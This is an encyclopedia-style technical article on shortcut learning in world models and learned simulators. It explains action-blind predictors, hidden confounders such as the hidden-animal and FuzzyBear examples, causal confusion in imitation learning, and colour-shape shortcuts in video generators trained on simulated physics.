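# Shortcut learning from co-occurrence in world models and other learned simulators

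## What world models learn from events that occur together

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts the future states or observations of an environment, usually given an action. For example, it might predict the next frame from a car's camera, given the last few frames and a movement of the steering wheel. World models are one kind of learned simulator, which is a model trained on data to stand in for a real process or a physics program. A neural network that imitates a climate model is also a learned simulator.

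World models and other learned simulators get their rules from records of what happened. Two objects, events, actions or conditions co-occur when they appear together in the records more often than they would if they were independent. A model can then predict one from the other without representing what causes what. The prediction works only while the two keep occurring together, and a user who tries a new action in a simulator is quite likely to produce one without the other.

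### Prediction, rollouts and their uses

Researchers disagree about how much the term "world model" covers. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) is stricter and requires that the predictions serve control, planning, simulation, evaluation or data generation, so a video generator does not qualify merely because its videos look plausible. The action-conditioned model, which takes an action as input and should predict that action's consequences, is central to both accounts.

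The standard training method, as Zhu describes it, is next-step prediction. At each step, the model receives the history h of past observations and actions and the current action a, and it outputs a probability distribution over the next observation o. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise log p(o | h, a), summed over every recorded step, so that the model assigns a high probability to what actually came next. The model's context is everything it receives besides the current action: past frames, the starting state, and sometimes a task description.

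One step is rarely enough, so users chain steps into a rollout, feeding each prediction back in to produce the next. For example, the small driving model in *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) takes as input the car's speed and rate of turn, plus four past frames reduced to maps that label each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It predicts the map 0.18 seconds ahead. The predicted map then replaces the oldest frame in the input, and the model predicts again, reaching 0.54 seconds after three steps. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for the imagined version.

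People use rollouts to plan, by generating one for each candidate action and choosing the best. They also use them to test a policy, the rule by which a robot or car selects its actions, and to train a policy on imagined experience instead of real driving or grasping. A commercial example is Apollo World, which the Chinese company Baidu unveiled on November 3, 2026. It simulates interactive road environments for training and testing autonomous vehicles, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in simulated environments* (2026). In all these uses, the model may have to predict the result of an action that nobody recorded in that situation.

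### Shortcuts in a classifier and in a simulator

The idea of a shortcut comes from work on classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Such a rule predicts well on the training data because of a correlation there, and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

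The usual illustration is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses this example throughout. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land behind them. A classifier that looks only at the background is then right 95% of the time, but it classifies every duck on a lawn as a landbird.

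Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it minimises the average error over all examples, and the images and labels do not specify which part of the picture should determine the answer. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe simplicity bias, which makes the problem more likely. Neural networks tend to settle on the simpler of two equally predictive patterns, and a blue background is simpler than the shape of a bill. They also contrast the average loss with the loss on the worst-off group, here the birds on the wrong background, which can be very high even when the average is low.

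A world model differs from the bird classifier in two ways that matter. The classifier's shortcut relies on an input that should be irrelevant. The typical shortcut in an action-conditioned model leaves out an input that is relevant, because the context already gives away which action came next and therefore what happened. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe this as action-conditioned prediction degenerating into behaviour prediction: the model forecasts what usually follows when the person or program that produced the data is in charge, whatever action the user supplies. (Shortcuts between other pairs of things, such as the colour of an object and its motion, are possible too.)

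The classifier and the world model also differ in who breaks the correlation. The classifier's shortcut works until someone brings photographs from a new place, whereas a world model's user routinely breaks the correlation by choosing the action. Setting one input by hand, regardless of what usually accompanies it, to see its own effect is called an intervention. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) distinguishes two distributions. The first, p(Y | H, A), is the distribution of outcomes Y among recorded cases with history H and action A. The second, P(Y | H, do(A = a)), is the distribution that would result if a controller set the action to a. A planner needs the second, but the training data directly supply only the first.

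*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that the training loss scores predictions only for the recorded action, whereas planning compares several candidate actions from the same moment. A model can therefore have a low prediction error even if its predictions change little when the action changes.

### Measuring co-occurrence

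A standard measure of how strongly two things go together is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

p(x, y) is the share of examples that contain both x and y, and p(x) p(y) is the share that would contain both if the two were independent. For example, in a set of 1,000 robot clips, the gripper might close on a handle in 200, a drawer might open in 200, and both might happen in 180. If the two events were independent, the share with both would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 40 clips. The actual share is 0.18, so the ratio is 4.5 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is about 1.5. The PMI would be 0 if both events happened in 40 clips, and about −1.4 if both happened in 10.

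Dividing by p(x) p(y) removes the effect of each thing's own frequency, so two objects do not get a high PMI simply because both are common and appear together in many images. PMI does not reveal causes, because the formula is symmetric in x and y, and a real effect (pulling the handle opens the drawer) can have the same PMI as an accident of data collection (the drawer opens whenever the lamp is on). A high PMI shows where a shortcut would improve a model's predictions.

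There is good evidence that PMI tracks accuracy in at least one kind of model. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (July 2025) computed PMI for pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. They then generated images that each showed a familiar object next to a second one, and asked CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to identify the first. Accuracy rose with the pair's PMI (a correlation of 0.97), and differed by 14 percentage points between the top and bottom 5% of PMI values. Larger models narrowed this gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The result supports the general claim that familiar things are harder to recognise in unusual combinations, but it is not a measurement of any simulator, since CLIP doesn't predict the future or take actions.

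### A predictor that ignores the action

A proposition in an appendix to *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robot world models, shows why training might leave the action unused. If each context in the training data always comes with the same action, then for every predictor that uses the action, another ignores it and fits the data exactly as well.

To prove this, let f(x, a) be any predictor that uses both the context x and the action a. By assumption, a rule π gives the recorded action for each context, so a = π(x) on every training example. We can then define a predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which takes only the context as input. Since h and f return the same number on every training example, they have the same average training loss.

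Two world models might be trained on recordings of a robot that always lifts a certain mug by its handle. The first learns how gripping the handle raises the mug, while the second learns only that the mug rises when it is in front of the gripper. Both fit the recordings equally well. But if the gripper closes on empty air, only the first model has a basis for predicting that the mug will stay on the table.

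Xu and colleagues state the proposition for a simplified task, predicting success or failure with a logistic loss, but the argument applies to any loss that depends only on the prediction and the recorded outcome. They note that the proposition shows that the shortcut is allowed, but does not show that a trained network will learn it. A network shares its parameters across contexts, so what it learns about actions in one kitchen may carry over to another where only one action occurs.

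The proposition also does not limit how complicated the action-blind predictor may be. Two camera images are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so in most real datasets each exact context occurs once, with one action. The assumption then holds trivially, which would make the shortcut available nearly everywhere. The shortcut is a concern in the narrower case where *similar* contexts come with similar actions, because the rule π is then simple and a network can learn it without memorising individual frames.

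Experiments on whether networks learn this shortcut have had mixed results. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo tested a setting where the shortcut could work well, because a car's motion over the last half second already predicts most of its motion over the next. In trained models, they replaced the real future action with one from another driving sequence and left the frames unchanged. On the Cityscapes dataset, the better of their two designs, when given the correct action, scored only 2.5 points higher than a model with no action input, on a 100-point measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. The wrong action lowered its score by 23.2 points. The model therefore relied heavily on the action, even though a model without it scored nearly as well. Some of that drop may come from implausible combinations, such as a high speed straight after a standstill, but substituting the average action,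 which is well within the normal range, still lowered the score by 17.1 points.

Nam and colleagues found evidence in the other direction. They held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how far the model's internal prediction moved. In four simulated environments, the prediction moved less in regions where the expert's goal left it little choice of action. In Push-T, for example, the expert has to push a T-shaped block to a target, so when it is far from the block it nearly always heads towards it. They acknowledge that low sensitivity does not prove a prediction wrong, but a partial shortcut would produce this pattern.

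### One hundred successes and five failures

The proposition describes data in which the action never varies. Some variation changes the calculation. Suppose a robot starts 105 times from exactly the same state. One hundred recorded grasps succeed, and five others, each a different movement from the successful ones, fail. The five failures are negative examples, meaning training examples in which the usual outcome does not follow. The term also covers outcomes that a training method pushes the model away from. The failures are also counterfactual branches, which are alternative continuations from the same starting state under a different action.

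A predictor that ignores the action must give all 105 grasps the same probability of success. The standard logarithmic loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. The probability that minimizes the average loss is the observed frequency, 100/105, or about 95.2%. The loss is then 0.049 nats for each success and 3.045 for each failure, so the average is (100 × 0.049 + 5 × 3.045) / 105, or about 0.19 nats per example. A predictor that uses the action can get its loss close to zero, because the action determines the outcome.

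So using the action can reduce the average loss by at most 0.19 nats. That may be too little for the model to learn to use it, particularly if success is only one of many things the model has to predict and most of the loss comes from textures, lighting and camera noise. Reweighting, which changes how often or how strongly existing examples count in training without adding new ones, increases the possible reduction. If each failure counts twenty times, the two groups have equal total weight, and the best prediction that ignores the action is a 50% chance of success. The loss from ignoring the action is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, on every example.

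| Training data | Best prediction that ignores the action | Loss per success | Loss per failure | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 successes, no failures, any weights | 100% | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 100 successes, 5 failures | 95.2% | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.19 |
| 100 successes, 5 failures counted 20 times each | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first row is the single-action case, or close to it. With no failures in the data, the action-blind predictor has zero loss on every example, so reweighting the examples leaves the loss at zero. Reweighting can help only if the data include at least one failure.

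Xu and colleagues prove a general version of the 0.69 result. For one success and one failure from the same context under different actions, any predictor that ignores the action has a combined loss of at least 2 log 2, an average of 0.69 each. A predictor that separates the two has a lower loss the further apart it puts them. Yu reaches the same conclusion from information theory, showing that the smallest possible error of a predictor without the action equals the mutual information between action and outcome, given the history. The mutual information depends on how often each action occurs. It is 0.19 nats if the 105 grasps occur equally often, and 0.69 if half the draws come from the failing group.

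The difference matters when a planner has to choose a grasp. The action-blind predictor gives all 105 grasps the same 95.2% chance of success, including the five that failed, so a planner cannot use it to choose among them, even though its average loss looks reasonable.

But equal weights have drawbacks, because counting five failures twenty times each adds no new examples. A large network can memorise the five and keep using the shortcut for everything else. Steinmann and colleagues report this tendency in overparameterised models, which have far more parameters than the data require. One hundred different failures would penalise the action-blind rule by the same 0.69 nats and would reveal much more about where grasps begin to fail. If the model still ignores the action, reweighting only lowers its forecast of success to 50% for good and bad grasps alike.

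### Missing data and accumulating error

Two other problems produce bad predictions that are easy to mistake for shortcuts. One is poor coverage, which means that the training data include too few of the possible combinations of state and action. Checking each variable separately can miss this problem. Nam and colleagues built tests in which every state and every action was familiar from training but their pairings were rare. Their Avoid-T task uses the same block and movements as Push-T, except that the agent has to steer clear of the block.

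Where a combination is absent altogether, the data may simply not contain the answer. Yu proves that two environments can produce identical recordings and still differ in what happens under an action that nobody took. No choice of loss or weights can decide between them. It takes a new observation, or an assumption about how the environment works. Better coverage need not remove another obstacle that Yu identifies, a hidden variable that affects both the recorded action and its outcome. (The "causal confusion" known from imitation learning is a different fault, in which a policy trained to copy an expert relies on things that merely accompany the expert's actions.)

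Thin coverage does not always lead to failure. When Nam and colleagues gave their models the true positions of objects instead of images, planning still worked on new tasks that involved only free movement. Planning got worse on tasks that required precise contact, where prediction errors often grew ten- to a thousandfold.

Shortcut learning and a lack of data are hard to separate completely, because missing combinations often allow a shortcut to add little to the training loss. Collecting more data from the same source is one practical way to tell them apart. Ten times as many recordings should help if the sample was too small, but if the problem is a shortcut, the new recordings repeat the old correlation. With 1,000 successes and 50 failures, for example, ignoring the action still adds only 0.19 nats per example to the loss. The errors also tend to differ. A model that relies on a shortcut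 tends to predict the usual outcome, often with high confidence, while a model that merely lacks data may predict almost anything.

The other problem is that errors accumulate over a rollout. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, so a slight blur or misplaced edge at the first step can become a serious mistake by the twentieth. This happens even to a model that handles actions correctly. In the Cityscapes experiment by Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, the better model scored 71.3 after one step and 59.5 after three, with the true action supplied throughout. Part of that decline is accumulated error, and part is the difficulty of predicting further ahead. A shortcut is already present at the first step, before the model takes any of its own predictions as input. Testing for one means starting from a single recorded state, changing only the action, and comparing the two one-step predictions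 with what each action really does.

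## When the recorded actions reveal what the model cannot see

People and programs usually choose their actions for a reason that may be missing from the data. For example, a driver might brake for a pedestrian outside the camera's view. A world model trained on such recordings can learn the wrong effect for an action because it relies heavily on the action as a clue to something it can't observe.

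### A hidden animal

The error can be calculated exactly in a toy example simplified from *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020). A walker in a forest meets an animal that is equally likely to be friendly or dangerous. An expert, who can see which it is, hugs friendly animals and walks away from dangerous ones, but does the opposite 5% of the time. Hugging a friendly animal earns a reward of +1, hugging a dangerous one earns −1, and walking away earns 0. The recordings contain only the action and the reward.

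In 2,000 encounters, the expert meets about 1,000 animals of each kind and hugs 950 friendly ones and 50 dangerous ones. The average reward for these hugs is (950 − 50) / 1,000, so a model that receives only the action learns to predict a reward of 0.90 for any hug. But a planner that hugs every animal without seeing it will hug a dangerous one half the time, so its average reward is 0.

The two numbers are averages under the two distributions that Yu distinguishes. Let s be the kind of animal, a the action and r the reward. For an action in the recordings,

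p(r | a) = Σₛ p(s | a) p(r | s, a)

and for an action that the planner sets,

p(r | do(a)) = Σₛ p(s) p(r | s, a)

The formulas differ only in how they weight the two kinds of animal. By Bayes' rule, p(s | a) is proportional to p(s) p(a | s), so it depends on how often the expert takes action a with each kind of animal. Here p(friendly | hug) = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025) = 0.95. The expert's hug is evidence of a friendly animal because the animal's friendliness led to the hug, whereas the planner chose to hug without knowing anything about the animal, so its hug is not evidence. Statisticians call the animal's friendliness a confounder, a variable that affects both the action and the outcome.

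The usual checks don't detect this error. Switching the action from walking away to hugging raises the predicted reward from 0 to 0.90, so the model responds to the action. The wrong prediction also scores better on held-out recordings of the same expert. Predicting 0.90 for every hug gives a mean squared error of 0.19, while predicting the correct value of 0 gives an error of 1. More recordings would only make the estimate of 0.90 more precise.

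*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) points out that a hidden variable is harmless if it did not influence the action. If the expert could not see the animal either, the recorded hugs would fall equally on both kinds and average 0. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes that an ordinary action-conditioned model can also learn the right effects if it receives the full state and has enough data. The question for a dataset is therefore whether whoever chose the actions knew something the model is not given. This is likely when a human operator watches a robot directly but the recordings keep only the view from its wrist camera.

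### Three corrections and when they fail

If the recordings also include the type of animal, the model can condition on it and learn that hugging a friendly animal earns +1 and hugging a dangerous one earns −1. Averaging these rewards using the animals' true frequencies, a calculation known as backdoor adjustment, gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. A planner that will see the animal before acting can also use the separate rewards to hug only the friendly ones, earning 0.5 per encounter on average.

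Another option is to randomise the actions. If a coin flip determines whether to hug, about 500 hugs go to each kind of animal and the average is 0, even if nobody records the animal. Mixing a little randomness into the expert's behaviour helps much less. If a coin flip determines the action in a fraction ε of encounters and the recordings do not mark which, the learned value is 0.90 × (1 − ε), so 10% randomness only lowers it to 0.81. The drawback of randomising is that someone has to hug dangerous animals. A simulator avoids this and also allows counterfactual branches, in which different actions are tried from the same saved state. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on world models that predict compressed representations, uses these branches to isolate an action's effect.

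Inverse-probability weighting keeps the expert's recordings but counts each example 1/p(a | s) times. The 950 friendly hugs each get a weight of 1/0.95, for a total of 1,000. The 50 dangerous hugs each get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, also for a total of 1,000, so the weighted average reward is 0.

The example of the five failed grasps also used a weight of 20, but to balance successes against failures. Here the weight undoes the expert's selection, and the totals for good and bad hugs match only because the two kinds of animal are equally common. If 80% of the animals were friendly, a forced hug would be worth 0.6. Inverse-probability weights would give that value, whereas giving good and bad hugs equal totals would still give 0. The weights also require a record of the animal. Without one, every hug has the same weight, 1/p(hug), and the average stays at 0.90.

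Now suppose the expert never errs. The recordings contain 1,000 friendly hugs, each with a weight of 1, and no dangerous ones, so the weighted average is +1. Conditioning on the animal fails too, because the data contain no reward for hugging a dangerous one. Both methods need every action to have some chance of occurring in every state, a condition called positivity. (Recordings of consistently careful drivers come close to violating it.)

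| Method | What the recordings must include | Value of a hug if the expert errs 5% of the time | Value if the expert never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | action, reward | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Condition on the animal | action, reward, animal | 0 | no estimate |
| Weight by 1/p(a \| s) | action, reward, animal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Randomise every action | action, reward | 0 | 0 |

Weighting becomes unreliable well before the expert is perfect. With an error rate of 0.1%, each dangerous hug has a weight of 1,000, and 1,000 dangerous encounters include one such hug on average. There is a 37% chance that they include none, in which case the estimate is +1. If they include two, the estimate is about −0.33. Rezende and colleagues mention this high variance as a reason to prefer conditioning.

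### Experiments on world models

A confounder can be present in the recordings but left out of the model. Rezende and colleagues studied partial models, which predict a later reward from a starting state and a sequence of actions without generating the observations in between. Skipping the observations saves a lot of computation, and MuZero, DeepMind's system for board games and Atari, plans with a model of this kind. But the agent that collected the data chose its actions based on those observations, so they confound a model that omits them. A well-trained model that generates every observation and uses it as input for later predictions does not have this problem.

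In the FuzzyBear environment, an agent meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns +1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. Hugging whichever animal appears is therefore worth 0.25 on average, but a partial model trained on an agent that mostly hugs teddy bears learns a value close to 1. A variant, AvoidFuzzyBear, adds the option of staying at home for a reward of 0.6. This is the better choice, since even an agent that always reacts correctly to the animal averages only 0.5 in the forest. The planner still chooses the forest because the model overestimates the value of a hug.

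Their correction adds one small input that lies between what the agent saw and what it did, such as the action it intended before random exploration replaced it. In the hidden-animal example, the 5% errors could be random slips by an expert who always intends to hug friendly animals and avoid dangerous ones. Intended hugs then earn +1 and accidental hugs earn −1. Each intention occurs half the time, so the estimated average reward for a forced hug is 0, even though nobody recorded the animal. The model also learns to predict the intention, so a planner can simulate different responses to it.

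To separate this bias from ordinary learning errors, the team first calculated what perfectly trained models would predict from data from 500 random policies in FuzzyBear. The ordinary partial model became more over-optimistic as the policy behind the data improved. With data from the best policy and no exploration, it predicted a reward of 1.0, twice the achievable maximum. So expert demonstrations, which are otherwise the most desirable data, cause the largest bias. The corrected model never predicted more reward than a planner could obtain.

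Trained networks showed the same problem. In AvoidFuzzyBear, an exhaustive search three levels deep consistently chose the forest when it used the ordinary model. In another test, the data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and reacted correctly to the bear 90% of the time. A policy trained only inside the ordinary model earned a reward below 0.6, while the model predicted a reward above 0.6. With the corrected model, the predicted and actual rewards were both 0.6.

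The ordinary model also led to lower scores in MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game. MuZero's search performed better than one might expect from the theory, partly because its value estimate after only the first action is unbiased, which makes the search less likely to explore the bad branch.

The last experiment used a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right. The models continued from three frames that did not show the food, using the actions of an agent that could find it. The corrected model generated food in about half of its rollouts, as it should, while the ordinary model generated it too often. Later in training, the agent's behaviour became nearly deterministic, and the corrected model also started to generate food too often. This resembles the case of the expert who never errs. The suggested remedy is to keep some random exploration in the data.

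These environments are small, and the correction suits agents whose internal computations are available. A human demonstrator's intended action is rarely recorded. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) proposes using proxy variables instead, recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden variable. The method recovers the expected reward, but only if the proxies meet certain mathematical conditions.

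### Policies that treat their own actions as evidence

A related error affects policies. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) considers sequence models that learn to predict an expert's actions and the observations that follow, then act by sampling from their own predictions. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, so p(prize | a) = 1, where a is the choice of box. Choosing without that knowledge finds the prize half the time, so p(prize | do(a)) = 1/2. A model that picks a box at random and then conditions on its choice as if the expert had made it predicts the prize with certainty, an error the paper calls a self-delusion.

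The error can grow over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best to a third (0.25/0.75) of their previous value. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 6 (0.6/0.1), so they double despite the loss.

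In the three published runs with this error, the model settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. When it treated past actions as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

In the proposed training method, the model acts and the expert then says what they would have done at that point. This requires an expert who is available and knows the hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues called the problem open for fixed recordings and argued that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve it. They expect little harm where the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

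*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes detecting this problem by training a model on pairs of demonstrations that share a hidden variable. If seeing one demonstration helps the model predict the other, the model lacks information that the experts had. In a task with an unsafe patch on a frozen lake, a policy based on this method crossed the lake when the patch was visible and rejected routes across it when the patch was hidden.

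### When extra information makes imitation worse

Giving a model more of what the expert saw corrects the hidden-animal example, but extra inputs can also make a policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. The brake light comes on whenever the expert brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. With the dashboard masked, the policy has to attend to pedestrians and drives better.

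To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained two versions of each policy on two control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. One version received the expert's previous action as an extra input, drawn on the screen as a symbol in the games. The other received random noise in its place in the control tasks and the unmodified image in the games. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical. The amount of data varied from 100 to 5,000 samples in MountainCar and from 10,000 to 800,000 in Pong. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

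They also reproduce driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one policy received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

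The policy with less information had a worse held-out score but did better on all three driving measures, although the spreads for interventions and collisions are wide.

Correlations could not identify the previous action as the harmful input. In MountainCar, it shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, more than one of the two real causes (0.377 bits) and less than the other (0.707 bits). De Haan and colleagues intervened instead. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and kept the one that earned the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap within tens of episodes.

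These results concern policies and do not carry over directly to world models. The previous action is often a legitimate input to a world model, because it helps determine how the car is moving now. The errors also have different causes, since the policy goes wrong by relying on a brake light it can see, whereas the world model goes wrong because the animal is hidden.

Later work on policies has mostly produced fixes for particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their previous action, using a method that needs no access to the environment during training. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) found another case in a small network that learns from human corrections to a robot's actions. If the network receives the robot's original action as input,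 it can cancel that action and imitate the human from scratch, so they removed that input. They regard causal confusion as an unsolved hazard of imitation learning, but note that some researchers attribute it instead to the policy's own mistakes leading it into unfamiliar situations.

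## Coloured shapes in simulated physics videos

In the examples of the expert who recognised the animal and the driver whose dashboard lit up, people's decisions left misleading traces in the data. Shortcuts can also form when the data doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kang, Yue and colleagues tested OpenAI's suggestion that video generators could become general simulators of the physical world if they were made large enough. They trained video models on simulated balls and squares whose motion follows entirely from the opening frames. The models take no actions and only continue the video.

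### Speeds inside and outside the training range

The simulator produced three kinds of video. In the first, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. In the second, two balls of different sizes collide head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In the third, a ball thrown sideways falls under gravity. Each video has 32 frames, 0.1 seconds apart. The training sets contained 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos.

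Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters from scratch, so that no earlier training could influence the result. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. These models learned to generate compressed versions of the videos, which came from a separate network that was trained beforehand and then frozen. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to determine a ball's speed.

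To measure errors, they located each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels and calculated its velocity from the change between frames. The error for a video is

e = (1 / (N |T|)) Σᵢ Σₜ | vᵢ(t) − v̂ᵢ(t) |

where v is the velocity in the generated video, v̂ is the simulator's true velocity, N is the number of balls and |T| is the number of usable frames. (They left out frames with a ball partly out of view and, for collisions, everything before the impact.) The measurement itself is slightly imprecise, so even the simulator's own videos of constant motion have an error of 0.010.

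The training videos used speeds from 1 to 4 units per second and radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units. On new examples within those ranges, the constant-motion error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most, which is close to the limit of the measurement. But the larger model's error was 0.427 when the speed, the radius or both were outside the training range.

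Training on more videos from the same range did not reliably reduce error outside it. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos, the middle-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A model with 456 million parameters did no better on constant motion. One would expect these results if the models had learned a shortcut.

### Breaking the link between colour and shape

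To find out what the models had learned instead of the laws, Kang and colleagues trained them on videos in which two attributes always went together, then separated the two. In one training set, every ball is red and every square is blue, and both shapes cover the same range of sizes and speeds. If balls and squares are equally common, "red" and "ball" occur together in half the videos, compared with a quarter if colour and shape were independent, so their PMI is log 2, or 0.69.

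When given three frames of a red square moving at constant speed, the model generates a red ball. It likewise turns a blue ball into a blue square, and it made these changes in all 1,400 test cases. No object in the training videos changed shape, but "red objects are balls" fit those videos as well as "objects keep their shape" did. The model followed the colour rule even when the input frames contradicted it.

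They repeated the test for every pair of four attributes:

| Attributes | Training videos | Test object | What the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | red balls, blue squares | red square | a red ball |
| Size and shape | one size for each shape | sizes swapped | same size, other shape |
| Velocity and shape | slow balls, fast squares | fast ball | a fast square |
| Colour and size | small red balls, large blue balls | large red ball | a red ball that shrinks |
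| Colour and velocity | slow red balls, fast blue balls | slow blue ball | a blue ball that speeds up |
| Size and velocity | one speed for each size | speeds swapped | same size, other speed |

This gives the order colour > size > velocity > shape. Of any two attributes, the model keeps the one further to the left and changes the other to match the training videos.

Some parts of this order are better supported than others. For pairs of attributes that didn't include shape, the first tests used only extreme values, such as radii of 0.7 and 1.4. When the training videos covered continuous ranges instead, the models mostly combined size and velocity correctly, with a slight preference for size at the extremes. An object's colour still changed its size a little and its speed a lot.

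Kang and colleagues suggest that the model keeps whichever attribute would take the most pixel changes to alter. A disc that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it, so turning one into the other changes about a fifth of the square's pixels, whereas recolouring the square changes all of them. They tested this with blue balls and red rings. Turning a ring into a ball means filling the hole as well as changing the outline, so shape should be harder to change. The red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring, so the model no longer always kept the colour. The order of priority among attributes therefore seems to depend on how the objects look, and it may not hold in richer videos.

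### Does the model copy its nearest example?

Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based" generalisation, meaning the model imitates the training example closest to an unfamiliar input instead of applying a general rule. Two further experiments with balls moving at constant speed support this interpretation.

In one experiment, the training speeds lay between 1.0 and 1.25 or between 3.75 and 4.0. The model tended to slow down or speed up a ball at a middle speed until it resembled one of the two groups. This counts against the simpler explanation that the model falls back on the average speed, which was about 2.5, in the middle of the gap. In the other experiment, the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and the test balls at 1.0 to 2.5. A model trained only on balls moving right made the slow balls too fast. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, a slow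 ball moving right occasionally turned round after the third frame and moved left.

Several other explanations fail. The compression network is not losing the motion, because compressing and restoring the constant-motion videos raises the measured error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. Replacing that network with the one from CogVideo, another video generator, gave the same preferences in the three pairings Kang and colleagues describe. Tripling the number of training steps made little difference. Extreme values alone do not make the models drift either, because sizes and speeds stayed accurate when Kang and colleagues repeated the colour tests with only red balls, so that nothing conflicted.

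They also gave the model the starting conditions in the collision task. Adding these as numbers slightly raised the error outside the training range, and adding them as text raised it considerably. Pretraining did not help in the one case they tested. After further training on constant motion, Stable Video Diffusion, a generator trained on internet videos, had an error of 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside it. The 89.5-million-parameter model trained from scratch had errors of 0.014 and 0.358.

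These checks are strong evidence that the training examples pull the predictions towards themselves, but "copying the nearest example" overstates the effect. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to the training balls moving right at 2.5 than to any moving left, yet it sometimes turned round. The pull also seems to be partial. If a model replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest trained one, the error on those tests would average about 1.0, assuming evenly spread test speeds. Even if a third of the tests changed only the radius and had no error, the overall average would be about 0.7, well above the reported 0.427.

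The collision results are also hard to explain by copying. Kang and colleagues removed square blocks from the range of starting velocities for the two balls. When familiar velocities surrounded a missing block, the model predicted outcomes inside it about as well as for familiar cases. This required producing new motions, so the model must have learned something smoother than a list of examples. The experiments do not show whether a red square becomes a ball because the model retrieves particular videos or because it has learned the general rule that red objects are balls, though either would be a shortcut.

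Evidence from commercial-style generators is less direct. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested three pretrained models by requesting particular physical values, mostly through text prompts, and measuring the values in the resulting videos. Neither a return to the nearest familiar value nor a single default value explained the errors. With CogVideoX, one random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) gave a ball an acceleration of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15, and another gave about 7.1. But ignoring a prompt differs from failing to continue a visible motion, and the models' training ranges are unknown.

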